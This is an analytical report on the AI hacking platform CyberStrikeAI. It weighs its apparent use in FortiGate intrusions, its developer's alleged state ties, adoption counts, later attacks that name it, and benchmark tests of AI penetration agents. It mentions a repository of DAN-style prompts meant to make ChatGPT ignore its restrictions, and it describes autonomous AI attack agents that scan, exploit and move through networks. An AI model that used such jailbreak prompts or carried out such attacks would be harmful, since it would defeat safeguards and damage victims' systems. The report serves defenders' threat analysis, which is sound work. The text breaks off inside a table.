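The CyberStrikeAI sighting falls in the middle of this change. Someone who was dissatisfied with HexStrike AI in December and had a custom system by February could easily have looked at other free platforms in January. The operator also seems to have kept up with the field, since Amazon found that the attack plans cited academic research on AI agents for hacking.

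The operator may also have found CyberStrikeAI inadequate. ARXON kept information about each victim from one request to the next, while CyberStrikeAI didn't do this automatically until late May. CHECKER2 processed firewalls in parallel, while CyberStrikeAI's queue ran tasks in order. These are serious shortcomings for someone with thousands of firewall configurations. But the accounts don't record the operator's opinion of CyberStrikeAI, so they don't establish that the operator rejected it.

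The operator could also have used CyberStrikeAI as a console for ARXON, since ARXON was an MCP server and CyberStrikeAI had been able to connect to outside MCP servers since November. In that case, we would expect an entry for ARXON in CyberStrikeAI's settings, or requests from CyberStrikeAI in ARXON's logs, but no published account reports either.

### Four explanations compared

Researchers found a custom system with its own logs and a separate agent with permission to run attack tools, but no sign of the CyberStrikeAI console after 30 January. If CyberStrikeAI ran the break-ins, its database should have held a large record of attacks on FortiGate devices and the networks behind them, and its console should have stayed in use through the busiest weeks. The operator would also have had little need to build another system for the same job.

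It is possible, but very unlikely, that the database was outside the exposed folder and the operator had hidden the console from scanners. The operator would then have been running two overlapping systems, carefully hiding one while leaving the other, along with stolen passwords, open to the internet.

FortiBleed, a later and much larger theft of FortiGate credentials, can make the link between CyberStrikeAI and the January break-ins look stronger than it is, because the tool names and targets are so similar. Help Net Security's *What the Fortibleed campaign means for organizations running FortiGate firewalls* (2026) reported that the FortiBleed attackers used an open-source AI agent called CyberStrike throughout. The security company Arctic Wolf examined tools from that campaign, including a program that labels itself "CyberStrike Harvester v1.5" and extracts passwords from captured network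 traffic. It found extensive automation but no independent proof that an AI was making decisions. Neither account says that CyberStrike and CyberStrikeAI are the same tool, or that the FortiBleed attackers were behind the January campaign.

The two campaigns have some other similarities. Arctic Wolf thinks, with low confidence, that the FortiBleed attackers speak Russian. Help Net Security lists "Technical_support" among the administrator accounts the attackers created, and the earlier operator used an account with the same name at the gas company. But attackers choose names like this because they look routine, so two groups could easily pick the same one. Even if one group ran both campaigns, the tools it used in June wouldn't show which program it had used in January.

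CyberStrikeAI might instead have done only the scanning. This fits the traffic to FortiGate devices and Amazon's description of the address as a source of scans. It fits the files less well, because Amazon found custom scripts for mass scanning, and the operator's own reconnaissance tool already ran gogo and Nuclei.

A smaller scanning role is harder to rule out. CyberStrikeAI could have examined a few selected machines, or searched FOFA and ZoomEye for exposed firewalls. Such a search sends no traffic to the firewalls, so it would leave nothing in the flow records between the server and its targets. Team Cymru could test for a larger role by comparing the server's traffic to FortiGate login ports before and after 30 January. If the scanning continued at the same rate once the console was gone, other software was probably doing it.

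The published accounts describe no signs of a second user, such as unrelated targets, notes in another language or files that had nothing to do with the campaign. We would expect such signs if someone other than the operator had installed the platform. The address probably didn't pass to a new user around the time of the sighting, since the host exposed similar folders in December and February. There is no evidence that the hosting company put several customers' machines behind the address, or that another intruder took over the carelessly run server, though both are possible. If the operator was a small group, one member may have installed CyberStrikeAI while another worked on ARXON, but the software would still belong to the operation.

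The remaining explanation, that the operator tried CyberStrikeAI and dropped it, is the most likely. If that is what happened, one would expect an operator with a habit of trying such platforms, an installation with default settings that disappeared fairly soon, and little or no trace of it in later work. All of this matches what researchers reported. But the explanation rests partly on what is missing from summaries of an incomplete set of files, and those summaries would look the same if the operator had used the platform more heavily and kept its records elsewhere.

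The operator may also have tested CyberStrikeAI on real victims, using some of the hundreds of compromised firewalls they had access to or the networks behind them. The banner and the flow records can't show whether the operator tested the software for an afternoon on their own machine or spent a week attacking other people's networks with it.

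## The developer's public record and the alleged ties to the Chinese state

In Team Cymru's article, Thomas assesses that CyberStrikeAI's developer, Ed1s0nZ, "has some ties to the Chinese government", based on the developer's GitHub activity. He also sees "a high likelihood" that Chinese state-sponsored groups may use the software. The evidence, none of which concerns the FortiGate break-ins, consists of the developer's other programs, a post to a project run by the security company Knownsec, and an award from CNNVD (a Chinese national database of software vulnerabilities) that later disappeared from the developer's profile.

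### The other repositories

Thomas lists three of the developer's other programs and writes that they suggest an interest in exploitation. The Hacker News (2026) lists three more. The table uses both sources' descriptions.

| Repository | What it does | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| watermark-tool | Hides invisible marks in documents and reads them back | Team Cymru |
| PrivHunterAI | Uses AI models to look for privilege escalation flaws in web traffic | Team Cymru |
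| InfiltrateX | Scans for privilege escalation flaws | Team Cymru |
| VigilantEye | Watches databases for exposed phone and identity-card numbers and sends alerts | The Hacker News |
| ChatGPTJailbreak | Collects prompts meant to make ChatGPT ignore its restrictions | The Hacker News |
| banana_blackmail | Ransomware written in Go | The Hacker News |

The watermarking program is weak evidence of an interest in exploitation, since organisations mark documents mainly to trace leaks. VigilantEye is also defensive. PrivHunterAI looks for privilege escalation flaws, which let an account do things that its permissions should prevent. The term often refers to taking full control of a computer after breaking in, but PrivHunterAI examines traffic passing through a proxy, a relay between a browser and a website. So it probably looks for mistakes in web applications, such as a page that shows one customer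 another customer's orders. Both attackers and defenders can use such a scanner, as they can CyberStrikeAI itself.

The jailbreak prompts ask ChatGPT to play an unrestricted character called DAN ("Do Anything Now") or to pretend to be in a developer mode. Prompts like these were widely shared online by early 2023, and collecting them takes no skill.

The ransomware is more troubling. Security researchers write and publish ransomware, usually to test whether backups and detection software work, but criminals can reuse it. The Hacker News describes the program in a few words and reports no victims. The code would be better evidence of the program's purpose than this description. Ransomware built for extortion needs a decryption key that the victim can't recover and a way to demand payment, whereas demonstration programs often have a fixed key in the source code. Even a fully working extortion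 program wouldn't connect the developer to a government, though it would be evidence about the developer's attitude to crime.

### Knownsec and the Starlink Project

On 19 December 2025 the developer posted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project of Knownsec 404, Knownsec's research team. According to Knownsec's *404 StarLink Project* (2020), the team started the project in August 2020 to share and maintain open-source security tools, because the existing ones were disorganised, uneven in quality and often abandoned. The name is a comparison to the satellite network, because the project is meant to link researchers in different areas. Early entries included a program that lists a website's subdomains and a browser extension for ZoomEye, Knownsec's device search engine.

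The project also accepts tools from outside the company. According to SourcePulse's *404StarLink*, the project vets these tools, offers technical support and promotes them in regular listings. More than 10,500 GitHub users have starred its repository. CyberStrikeAI was six weeks old in mid-December, so its author had an obvious reason to want it listed there.

The developer added ZoomEye searches to CyberStrikeAI on the same day as the post, according to the project's changelog, possibly to please Knownsec's reviewers. The developer had added FOFA, a competing search engine, twelve days earlier, so the ZoomEye addition doesn't suggest an exclusive relationship.

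The suspicion comes from the rest of Knownsec's business. More than 12,000 of the company's internal files leaked in November 2025. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak*, based on images of 65 of them, concludes that Knownsec has a "shadow organization" working for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. Resecurity obtained the complete data set and found offensive tools and evidence of targets around the world. It also reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson denied knowing of any breach at Knownsec. WireScreen (2026) compared the files with ownership, investment and procurement records and found extensive ties to the Chinese military. The conclusion that Knownsec works for the state is well supported and does not rest on the leak alone.

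The developer's post is much weaker evidence of ties to the Chinese state. It gave Knownsec only what the company could already have downloaded from GitHub. An American programmer who gets a tool listed by a large technology company doesn't become involved in that company's Pentagon contracts. Thomas doesn't report that Knownsec paid for the work, received a private version or assigned its own staff to the code, any of which would make the post stronger evidence.

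The leak probably contains nothing about CyberStrikeAI, because the files became public in the same month as the software's first commit. The developer, Ed1s0nZ, could still appear in them in connection with earlier work, but Thomas doesn't report this and uses reporting on the leak only to describe what Knownsec does.

### The CNNVD award

On 5 January 2026 the developer added a "Level 2 Contribution Award (Individual)" from CNNVD's 2024 vulnerability reward programme to their GitHub profile. CNNVD is one of China's two national vulnerability databases. The China Information Security Evaluation Center runs it and the MSS oversees it, according to Edwards's *Red Vulns Rising*, a study for the security company Bitsight. China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, runs the other database, CNVD, mainly to catalogue flaws and warn defenders.

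Thomas, citing Bitsight, describes the reward programme as "arguably" a way for the Chinese Communist Party to collect zero-days, which are flaws that the product's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed. Edwards does describe CNNVD as built to feed China's offensive capabilities, but he mostly analyses the databases' published entries, which look unremarkable. CNNVD copies nearly everything in CVE, the standard international list of vulnerabilities. Only 0.55% of the CNNVD entries that Edwards could compare appeared before their CVE counterparts, and these tended to be less severe. This is weak evidence either way, since the published data wouldn't include flaws that the ministry kept for its own use.

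Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* provides older but more direct evidence. It examined 300 vulnerabilities that had unusual publication delays or were associated with malware used by Chinese hacking groups. It concluded that the MSS probably assessed serious flaws for use in its own operations before CNNVD published them. This means a flaw reported to CNNVD may well reach state hackers. After the study came out, CNNVD changed the publication dates of the outliers, which Recorded Future interpreted as an attempt to hide the assessment process.

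People have ordinary reasons to report flaws there anyway. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* lists money, certificates, honorary titles and better access to government contracts among the rewards. Hundreds of organisations belong to CNNVD's network of technical support units, according to *国家信息安全漏洞库发布新一期名单 360获评核心级技术支撑单位* (Gu, 2026), a Chinese news report about the security company 360. Gu also reports that 360 has received a level 2 award for vulnerability contributions and several other honours from CNNVD. Another Chinese security company, NSFOCUS, announced a CNVD award on its English-language website.

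So Chinese companies advertise these awards as credentials, and displaying one is normal. That doesn't make the awards harmless, because Recorded Future names both 360 and NSFOCUS among the companies that supply vulnerabilities to the government. Individual awards may be rarer than corporate ones, but neither Thomas nor Gu reports how many people received them.

If the profile was accurate, the developer probably reported at least one flaw to a database that an intelligence agency oversees. That would be a real dealing with the state, and a more direct tie than the Starlink post. But the award was for 2024, the year before the developer published CyberStrikeAI, so it can't have been a reward for publishing the tool. The developer would look more like a researcher collecting certificates if they had also told the products' makers, who then fixed the flaws promptly, and more like a regular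 supplier to state hackers if Chinese state groups had used the flaws before the makers knew about them.

### What the law requires of people who find vulnerabilities

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, issued in July 2021, took effect that September. Accounts differ on who must report. Recorded Future writes that all discovered vulnerabilities must go to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, and Edwards summarises the rules similarly. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) places the duty on companies that provide network products. TechNadu's article-by-article summary, *China Introduced New Rules for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, supports this narrower reading. It says the provider must report to the ministry, while an individual user who finds a flaw is only "encouraged" to tell the provider.

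The law firm Han Kun notes that the rules also apply to individuals who discover, collect or publish vulnerabilities. Edwards lists bans on releasing details of a flaw before a patch exists, sharing code that exploits it, and exaggerating how serious it is. A researcher in China therefore has fewer ways to earn a public reputation from a discovery than one in Europe or the United States. In 2018 the government also stopped Chinese researchers from entering hacking contests abroad, which probably made domestic awards more attractive.

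An ordinary vulnerability report can reach the MSS even if the researcher never contacts it. The researcher tells a Chinese manufacturer, which has to tell MIIT. MIIT passes the information to CNCERT, whose partners can read it through CNVD. A later Atlantic Council study found that those partners include the MSS's Beijing office. Almost anyone who reports flaws in Chinese products could therefore have an indirect connection to the MSS.

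The CNNVD award reflects a bit more than that, because CNNVD is separate from MIIT's database and, on the narrower reading, the rules didn't oblige an individual to report anything to either. The developer apparently chose to take part in the reward programme, though perhaps more for money or a certificate than to help the MSS.

### The deletion

The line about the award later disappeared from the developer's profile. Thomas doesn't say when, but it must have been between 5 January and 2 March, when he published his article. He first describes this as "potentially" an effort to cover up ties to an MSS-affiliated organisation. By the end of the article, without presenting further evidence, he writes that it "points to an active effort to obscure these state ties", probably to keep the tool viable as it became more popular.

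The developer may have removed the award from their profile because they thought it meant nothing to foreign users or would put them off. More reporting on Knownsec's state work also appeared in January, which may have made any association with the MSS embarrassing. Removing the line for that reason would be a kind of concealment, but the developer could have done it even if they had nothing to hide except the award.

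The deletion was also a poor way to hide the award from an investigator. The Hacker News reports that the text was in a README file in a repository named after the account. GitHub keeps earlier versions of such files, and anyone can view them unless the owner erases the history. Thomas gave the exact day the developer added the line, so he may well have used that history. Someone covering up secret work for an intelligence agency would have had good reason to erase it.

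The project's page is further evidence against a cover-up. In a copy of the README from June 2026, the developer still announces that CyberStrikeAI "has joined 404Starlink", more than three months after Thomas publicly linked Knownsec to the MSS and the PLA. It would be strange to hide a vulnerability database's award while still advertising a connection to Knownsec, whose military ties are well documented. This isn't conclusive, because the developer may have thought the listing was too widely known to be worth removing, or may have kept it to attract users.

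The timing of the deletion would be more informative. Thomas's interpretation would be fairly plausible if the developer removed only this line, just after Amazon's report drew attention to the server or after a researcher asked about the award. The deletion would mean very little if it was part of a general rewrite of the profile that also removed other awards and old projects.

ThreatBook announced its purchase of the software in September 2026, and by mid-November Trendshift listed the repository under the account AIPentest instead of Ed1s0nZ. The change is more likely to reflect a transfer to a new owner than an attempt to hide the author.

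### Whether the developer has "some ties"

"Some ties to the Chinese government" could mean anything from accepting a certificate to taking orders from an intelligence officer. Thomas's claim is probably true in its weakest sense. The developer submitted software to a project run by a state contractor and reported receiving an award from a database that the MSS oversees. The award is the better evidence, although it rests on the developer's own statement.

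The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. It would show that the developer worked for the state only if such behavior were much more common among people who do that work than among other Chinese security researchers, but seeking a listing for a tool and displaying an award are common in both groups. Thomas presents the two facts as if they reinforced each other, but a developer who simply wanted recognition would probably do both. The June README fits this explanation, since it also advertises a "TCH Top-Ranked" distinction for AI penetration-testing projects.

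Thomas reports no evidence of a contract, a salary, assigned tasks or privileged access for a government customer, any of which would justify a stronger conclusion. His word "some" is appropriately cautious, but a reader who sees it next to an account of Knownsec's espionage work could easily imagine a closer relationship.

### Whether state-sponsored groups are likely to use the software

Thomas bases his "high likelihood" forecast on the developer's interactions with Knownsec and CNNVD. The forecast is reasonable, but those interactions are weak evidence for it. State-sponsored groups have long used publicly available attack tools, and CyberStrikeAI was free and had Chinese documentation. A Chinese state group could have downloaded it without the developer's knowledge, wherever the developer lived and with or without any contact with Knownsec or CNNVD.

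The Starlink listing may have made a small difference by making people at Knownsec aware of the software, including any who work on state contracts, but the listing also reached thousands of other people. The developer's contacts would matter much more if they gave state groups something the public lacked, such as an unreleased version or help adapting the software to a particular operation.

The wording also makes the forecast hard to test. Thomas writes of a high likelihood that state groups "may" use the tool, which would be true even if none ever did. A clearer forecast would be that within a year, investigators will find CyberStrikeAI in an intrusion they attribute to a Chinese state-sponsored group on other grounds. Such a finding would be evidence of which tools the group uses, but it would reveal little about the developer's relationship with the government.

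If the developer did work for an intelligence agency, the software's users would also have reason to worry, because a hidden function could send CyberStrikeAI's records of their clients' weaknesses elsewhere. Thomas doesn't report finding such a function, and other researchers could check for one because the code was public.

### The developer and the operator

The only malicious user Thomas identifies is the Russian-speaking operator of the FortiGate campaign. The operator need not have had much in common with the developer, because anyone could copy CyberStrikeAI from GitHub and start it with a few commands, without registering or asking permission. The developer would normally not have known who was running it or against whom.

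The fact that a Chinese developer wrote the software and a Russian-speaking operator used it is therefore not evidence that the two cooperated, still less that China and Russia did. Evidence of cooperation would include private messages between the developer and the operator, shared servers, a non-public version of the software, or code changes made to solve problems in this campaign. Neither Amazon nor Thomas reports any of these. A question from the operator in one of the project's public chat groups would count only if it showed that the developer knew about the break-ins.

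## How many servers ran CyberStrikeAI, and how its use has grown

Nobody had to register to run CyberStrikeAI, so there is no list of its users. Team Cymru estimated its spread by counting servers. The company's stored scans showed the CyberStrikeAI banner at 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Based largely on this count and the servers' locations, Team Cymru forecast that adoption would accelerate and that Chinese-speaking attackers would favour the tool.

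### The 21 addresses

Team Cymru's list gives the hosting company, estimated location and last sighting of each server.

| Location | Addresses | Last seen 23–26 February | Last seen by 12 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Singapore | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| United States | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 11 | 10 |

The figure of 21 is the total over more than five weeks, not the number of servers running at once. The 11 in the third column were probably still running when the observation period ended, since scanners can take a few days to return to an address. The other ten last appeared in the records at least 18 days before Team Cymru published the list. The company advised security teams to watch for all 21 addresses, but cloud providers soon rent abandoned addresses to other customers, so an alert about one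 of those ten could easily have pointed to an innocent customer.

Ordinary cloud providers hosted most of the servers. Ten were with Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei, and four with DigitalOcean, Vultr and Contabo. Students, companies and criminals all rent servers from such providers, so the choice of host is almost no evidence of what a server was used for.

The locations are a little more informative. Of the 21 addresses, 16 were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong, which Team Cymru groups as Chinese-speaking places. But Singapore is one of Asia's main hosting centres, and three of its six servers were with DigitalOcean or Contabo, which have customers worldwide. The nine servers in mainland China are better evidence of Chinese users, because Chinese law requires hosting companies to check their customers' identities. That requirement is also a weak reason to doubt that most of the nine belonged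 to criminals, although a criminal can rent a server through a stolen account.

The true number of installations was almost certainly higher than 21, because scans miss consoles that outsiders can't reach or whose owners have changed the banner. In IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), the security company Check Point likewise said that many installations of the similar platform ARTEX were probably behind firewalls or on local networks. Professional testers and careful attackers have reasons to hide their consoles, so the visible servers probably overrepresent people who kept the default settings.

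The number of users could still have been lower than 21, because one person can rent several machines. Two of the Singapore addresses were with DigitalOcean and last appeared a day apart, as they would if someone had deleted one server and rented another. Some of the servers may also have been decoys set up by security companies. Duplicates can distort larger counts too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, the scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX console in November, but about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving roughly 815 that looked like separate installations.

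### From servers to threat actors

Team Cymru expected CyberStrikeAI to "continue to see strong adoption among Chinese-speaking threat actors", because so many of the servers were in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. Team Cymru was treating the people running the servers as attackers, but only one of the 21 addresses has a published link to an attack. That address is the Swiss server from the FortiGate break-ins, whose operator spoke Russian, so in March no Chinese-speaking attacker was known to be using the tool.

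We can't tell from the servers' locations what share of CyberStrikeAI's users were attackers. The tool had a Chinese author and Chinese documentation, so we would expect Chinese speakers to be overrepresented among the testers and students who used it as well as the criminals. The servers would be in much the same places whether half of the users were attackers or one in fifty.

Evidence about individual servers would help more. Team Cymru reports traffic to FortiGate devices from the Swiss address, but not from the other 20. A server that contacted the login pages of hundreds of unrelated organisations in many countries would very probably belong to an attacker, since a tester's server would normally contact only a few clients. A victim's logs or the console's own database would be better still. Check Point found ten ARTEX consoles with exposed databases and could read the operators' instructions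 in them.

### Stars and forks

GitHub users can star a project, which is much like bookmarking it, or fork it, which copies it to their own account. The counts below come, in date order, from SourcePulse's *CyberStrikeAI by Ed1s0nZ*, the tool tracker Beam, the directory page *Repository Issues*, DEV.co, an archived GitHub page cited by The Hacker News, and Trendshift.

| Date in 2026 | Stars | Forks |
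|---|---|---|
| Late February | 835 | not given |
| Late May | about 3,800 | 642 |
| 12 June | 4,060 | 692 |
| Late July | about 5,000 | 813 |
| 10 October | over 7,400 | over 1,300 |
| Mid-November | about 8,700 | about 2,000 |

The project gained about 230 stars a month before March and about 900 a month afterwards, but the rate didn't keep climbing after that jump. The timing suggests that the warnings attracted users. CyberStrikeAI was on GitHub's list of trending projects from 6 to 8 March, reaching fourth place, days after Thomas's article and the press coverage of it.

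Interest surged again in October. According to Trendshift's daily figures, the project gained 518 stars from 9 to 12 October, more than a quarter of its new stars for the two months to mid-November. Until 7 October it had one new fork for every four or five new stars, and from then on about one for every two. A likely reason for the extra forks is that people expected the software to disappear. On 10 October a post on X recommended several AI hacking tools and urged readers to fork them before they were gone. The post can't have started the surge, which began a day earlier, but the worry was reasonable, since ARTEX's creator took down the original version of that tool the same month. A fork survives when the owner deletes the original, so these copies outlasted ThreatBook's withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI in November.

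Stars measure interest in a project but are a poor guide to its misuse. Starring takes one click and doesn't involve downloading the software. Defenders, students and journalists star hacking tools to track them, and the star normally stays after they lose interest. An attacker can download the software without an account and has a good reason not to leave a public record. Forks are slightly better evidence that people wanted to keep the code, but many forks are never run.

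### Later scans

Later scans are a better test of the forecast that adoption would accelerate. On 23 November the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, counted more than 4,200 servers running AI attack frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 6% of them were linked to CyberStrikeAI, which is about 250 servers.

That is about 12 times Team Cymru's total, and the real growth may have been larger, because Shadowserver's figure is for a single day and Team Cymru's covers five weeks. But Shadowserver may also have been better at recognising the software. Its count of all frameworks had risen by more than 500 servers from under 3,700 the day before, which looks more like improved detection than new installations. Scanners can also disagree widely. In early November Censys found 1,465 exposed ARTEX consoles and Check Point found 1,608, while Shadowserver's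 figures imply about 3,650 later in the month.

The whole increase would be hard to explain this way, though. Censys found 70 machines running both CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX. That is more than three times Team Cymru's total, and it leaves out every server running CyberStrikeAI without ARTEX. Team Cymru's forecast of growth was therefore correct, but it was easy to get right. Team Cymru gave no number or deadline, and the software was free, new and running on very few servers at the time.

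Use of ARTEX grew far more. Its author released it in July, eight months after CyberStrikeAI first appeared, and by late November Shadowserver was finding more than 14 times as many servers running ARTEX as running CyberStrikeAI. As with the earlier count, neither count separates attackers from people doing authorized tests.

### Attacks that name CyberStrikeAI

Investigators had linked CyberStrikeAI to several more attacks by December 2026. The security company Kaspersky gave the most detailed account after studying break-ins at educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. *Kaspersky, eğitim kurumlarına yönelik yapay zeka ajanlı saldırıları ortaya çıkardı*, a Turkish news report of the company's statement, dates the attacks to September and October.

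CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026) describes one intrusion that Kaspersky reconstructed. The attackers first worked by hand through a compromised database server, gathering information and preparing their tools, then paused for two weeks. When they returned, they installed CyberStrikeAI's implant, the program it uses to control a compromised machine. They had taken over the network's administrator accounts within three or four days. In the last stage, which took less than an hour, they moved between computers, collected passwords and exported a database.

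This is much better evidence than the banner in the FortiGate case, because Kaspersky could examine what the software did to the victims. Its products detected the implant and the traffic between it and the attackers' server. (The FortiGate operator couldn't have used this implant, which the developer added in the spring.)

It is less certain how much of the work the AI model did. The model ran on the attackers' server and the implant never contacted an AI service, so on the victim's computer a command from the model would look the same as one typed by a person. One clue is the agent's speed. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), it took two minutes to examine the first machine and secure continued access, then spent about five hours mapping the network. An ordinary script could also do the first two steps in two minutes. Kaspersky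 concluded that the model planned the steps and generated the commands.

The other reports give less evidence. The security company TrendAI investigated the attacker who used 44 of the platform's agents. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* adds that in a short period in October the system checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. The system produced a report on each in the same format, with a separate evidence log, which is a good sign that the work was automated. NDTV gives no number of successful break-ins. On 4 November India's computer emergency response team warned that a group called Crafty Falcon was attacking financial and cryptocurrency organisations with several AI tools, including CyberStrikeAI. Microsoft's case at an internet provider is more like the FortiGate one, because the evidence is again a console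 found on the intruder's server.

Most of these reports date from October and November. Attackers may have started using the platform more once it could control compromised machines. But security companies were looking harder for such tools by then, because ARTEX had been in the news since early October. They may have missed earlier cases.

Kaspersky's investigation is the best support for Team Cymru's other forecast, that Chinese-speaking attackers would favour the tool. The scripts contained comments in Chinese, and the attackers used a Chinese online service and mostly restarted their server during business hours in China's time zone. These clues make a Chinese-speaking operator fairly likely, though Kaspersky said they don't identify the attackers or show that a single operator controlled all the servers. Kaspersky also mentioned the software's Chinese origin, but that is weak evidence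 because the FortiGate operator used the same software and wrote notes in Russian.

One such campaign shows that Chinese-speaking attackers probably use CyberStrikeAI, but not that they prefer it. A preference for ARTEX is better documented. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that by late November Microsoft had seen ARTEX used by four China-linked groups, including Salt Typhoon, and two groups linked to North Korea. The security company CrowdStrike found a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Thomas's further forecast, that Chinese state-sponsored groups may use CyberStrikeAI, has no comparable support. Kaspersky did not connect its case to any known group, and the coverage of Crafty Falcon doesn't describe that group as working for a state.

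## Whether such platforms help attackers: other cases and controlled tests

In the outlook to its March article, Team Cymru told defenders to prepare for a near future in which tools like CyberStrikeAI "significantly lower the barrier to entry for complex network exploitation". The company gave no measurements to support this forecast. Whether the forecast is right is also a separate question from what happened in the FortiGate break-ins, because the platform could help attackers a great deal even if the operator in those break-ins barely used it.

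A "lower barrier" could mean that beginners carry out attacks they couldn't have managed before. People also use the phrase when a capable attacker reaches many more targets or an expert finishes sooner. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. Volume doubles if the same attackers work twice as fast, even if no beginner has become able to attack.

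To find out what CyberStrikeAI adds to the model it runs on, we need to compare it with the same model in a general coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which can already write programs and run commands. Most warnings about such platforms instead compare them with using no AI.

### HexStrike AI and Villager

Security companies gave much the same warning about two earlier platforms in September 2025. One was HexStrike AI, which appeared around the time Citrix disclosed three serious flaws in NetScaler, a device that manages traffic and remote access for companies. In the 12 hours after the disclosure, Check Point saw people on underground forums discussing how to use HexStrike AI against NetScaler devices. One post, in Russian, claimed success. Other people were selling lists of apparently vulnerable devices they had found with the tool.

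Forum posts are weak evidence for Check Point's claim that the skill barrier "seems to have collapsed", because people who sell things on such forums have reason to exaggerate. Check Point names no victim and doesn't describe examining a device compromised with HexStrike AI. Finding vulnerable devices is also much easier than breaking into them. Attackers were already exploiting the worst of the three flaws by other means, so even a confirmed break-in wouldn't have shown that the attacker needed the tool.

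Check Point's most striking figure is also unclear, because its article describes it in two ways. The summary reports attackers' claims that HexStrike AI cut exploitation from days to under ten minutes. Later, the article gives ten minutes as the time needed to *initiate* a task that would take a person days or weeks.

The FortiGate operator's logs are better evidence of real use, though the operator soon replaced HexStrike AI with custom tools.

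The other platform was Villager. A Chinese group called Cyberspike released it on 23 July 2025 on the Python Package Index, a public library of software. In *Cyberspike Villager*, a report for the AI security company Straiker, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) describe a system that takes a goal in plain language, splits it into tasks and has DeepSeek's models run security tools. They counted 10,030 downloads in about seven weeks.

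That is about 200 a day, but Regalado and Rousseau saw only a little over 200 every three days during their investigation, so many of the downloads probably came in an early burst. Automated mirrors and security scanners routinely copy new packages from the index and could account for much of that burst. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* attributes the downloads to "hackers" in its headline, although the index doesn't record who downloads a package or why.

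Regalado and Rousseau also write that they found Villager "in active use on VirusTotal", a service that checks uploaded files for malware. An upload shows that somebody had a copy of the file, and that person may well have been a defender who found it suspicious. Regalado and Rousseau describe in detail only uploads of Cyberspike's earlier product, not Villager, and they name no victim of either.

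More worryingly, they found that the earlier product contained AsyncRAT, a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers, along with plugins for recording keystrokes and hijacking webcams. Villager itself deletes its working environments, including activity logs, after 24 hours. These features are decent evidence that criminals would find Cyberspike's products attractive, but little evidence of whether a beginner could succeed with Villager.

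### A test of CyberStrikeAI itself

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, tested CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI on 70 web systems, each with a publicly known flaw. Each platform had to identify a system's flaw and then try to exploit it. If it couldn't identify the flaw, the researchers supplied the answer so that they could still test whether it could exploit the flaw. They ran each platform with GPT-5 and with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and tested each combination with and without a knowledge base of templates for exploiting known flaws.

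| Platform and model | Named, without knowledge base | Exploited, without | Named, with knowledge base | Exploited, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 39 | 59 | 54 |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 32 | 31 | 61 | 45 |
| HexStrike AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 43 | 61 | 57 |
| HexStrike AI, GPT-5 | 33 | 38 | 56 | 54 |

The numbers are out of 70 systems. The "exploited" columns include systems where the researchers had supplied the name of the flaw, which a real attacker would not be given. So without the knowledge base, CyberStrikeAI could have both identified and exploited at most 39 systems by itself, and possibly far fewer.

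The knowledge base made a bigger difference than the choice of platform. It raised the number of exploited systems by 14 to 16 in every row, while switching platforms with the same model changed it by three to nine. CyberStrikeAI lets users add such material, but in this test the researchers had collected and checked it first. A beginner would have to find it and judge its quality.

In a further test, five platforms used Gemini 3 Pro with no knowledge base against 50 of the systems. Each platform exploited between 24 and 33 of them. CyberStrikeAI exploited 29, so it was fairly typical of its kind.

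The main weakness of this study, for our purposes, is that Yu and colleagues didn't run either model without a platform. A plain coding agent with Gemini 3 Pro might have exploited 20 of the 70 systems or 50, so we can't tell how much CyberStrikeAI contributed. They also classify CyberStrikeAI as a single-agent design, which suggests they didn't use the multi-agent modes it had gained by April. The sandbox had no defenders to notice and respond to attacks. The reliance on known flaws is less of a problem, because low-skilled attackers mostly depend on them.

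### The same model in a general agent and a dedicated system

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) made the missing comparison for similar systems in *Baselines Before Architecture*. They used 104 web challenges, each with a hidden string that an agent can reach only by exploiting the application. They ran Codex twice with each model, without adding anything specific to security. They compared its average score with the published scores of two dedicated penetration-testing systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, that had used the same or similar models.

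In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested one mid-range model, alias2-mini, in five harnesses, with 33 capture-the-flag challenges for each harness. One of the harnesses was CAI, a dedicated security framework.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic target, a university's working computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses and gave the same job to several AI systems, including their own, ARTEMIS (not to be confused with ARTEX). They scored each finding on technical difficulty and severity.

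| Study | Model | General coding agent | Dedicated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhakal and colleagues | GPT-5 | Codex, 67.3% | MAPTA, 76.9% |
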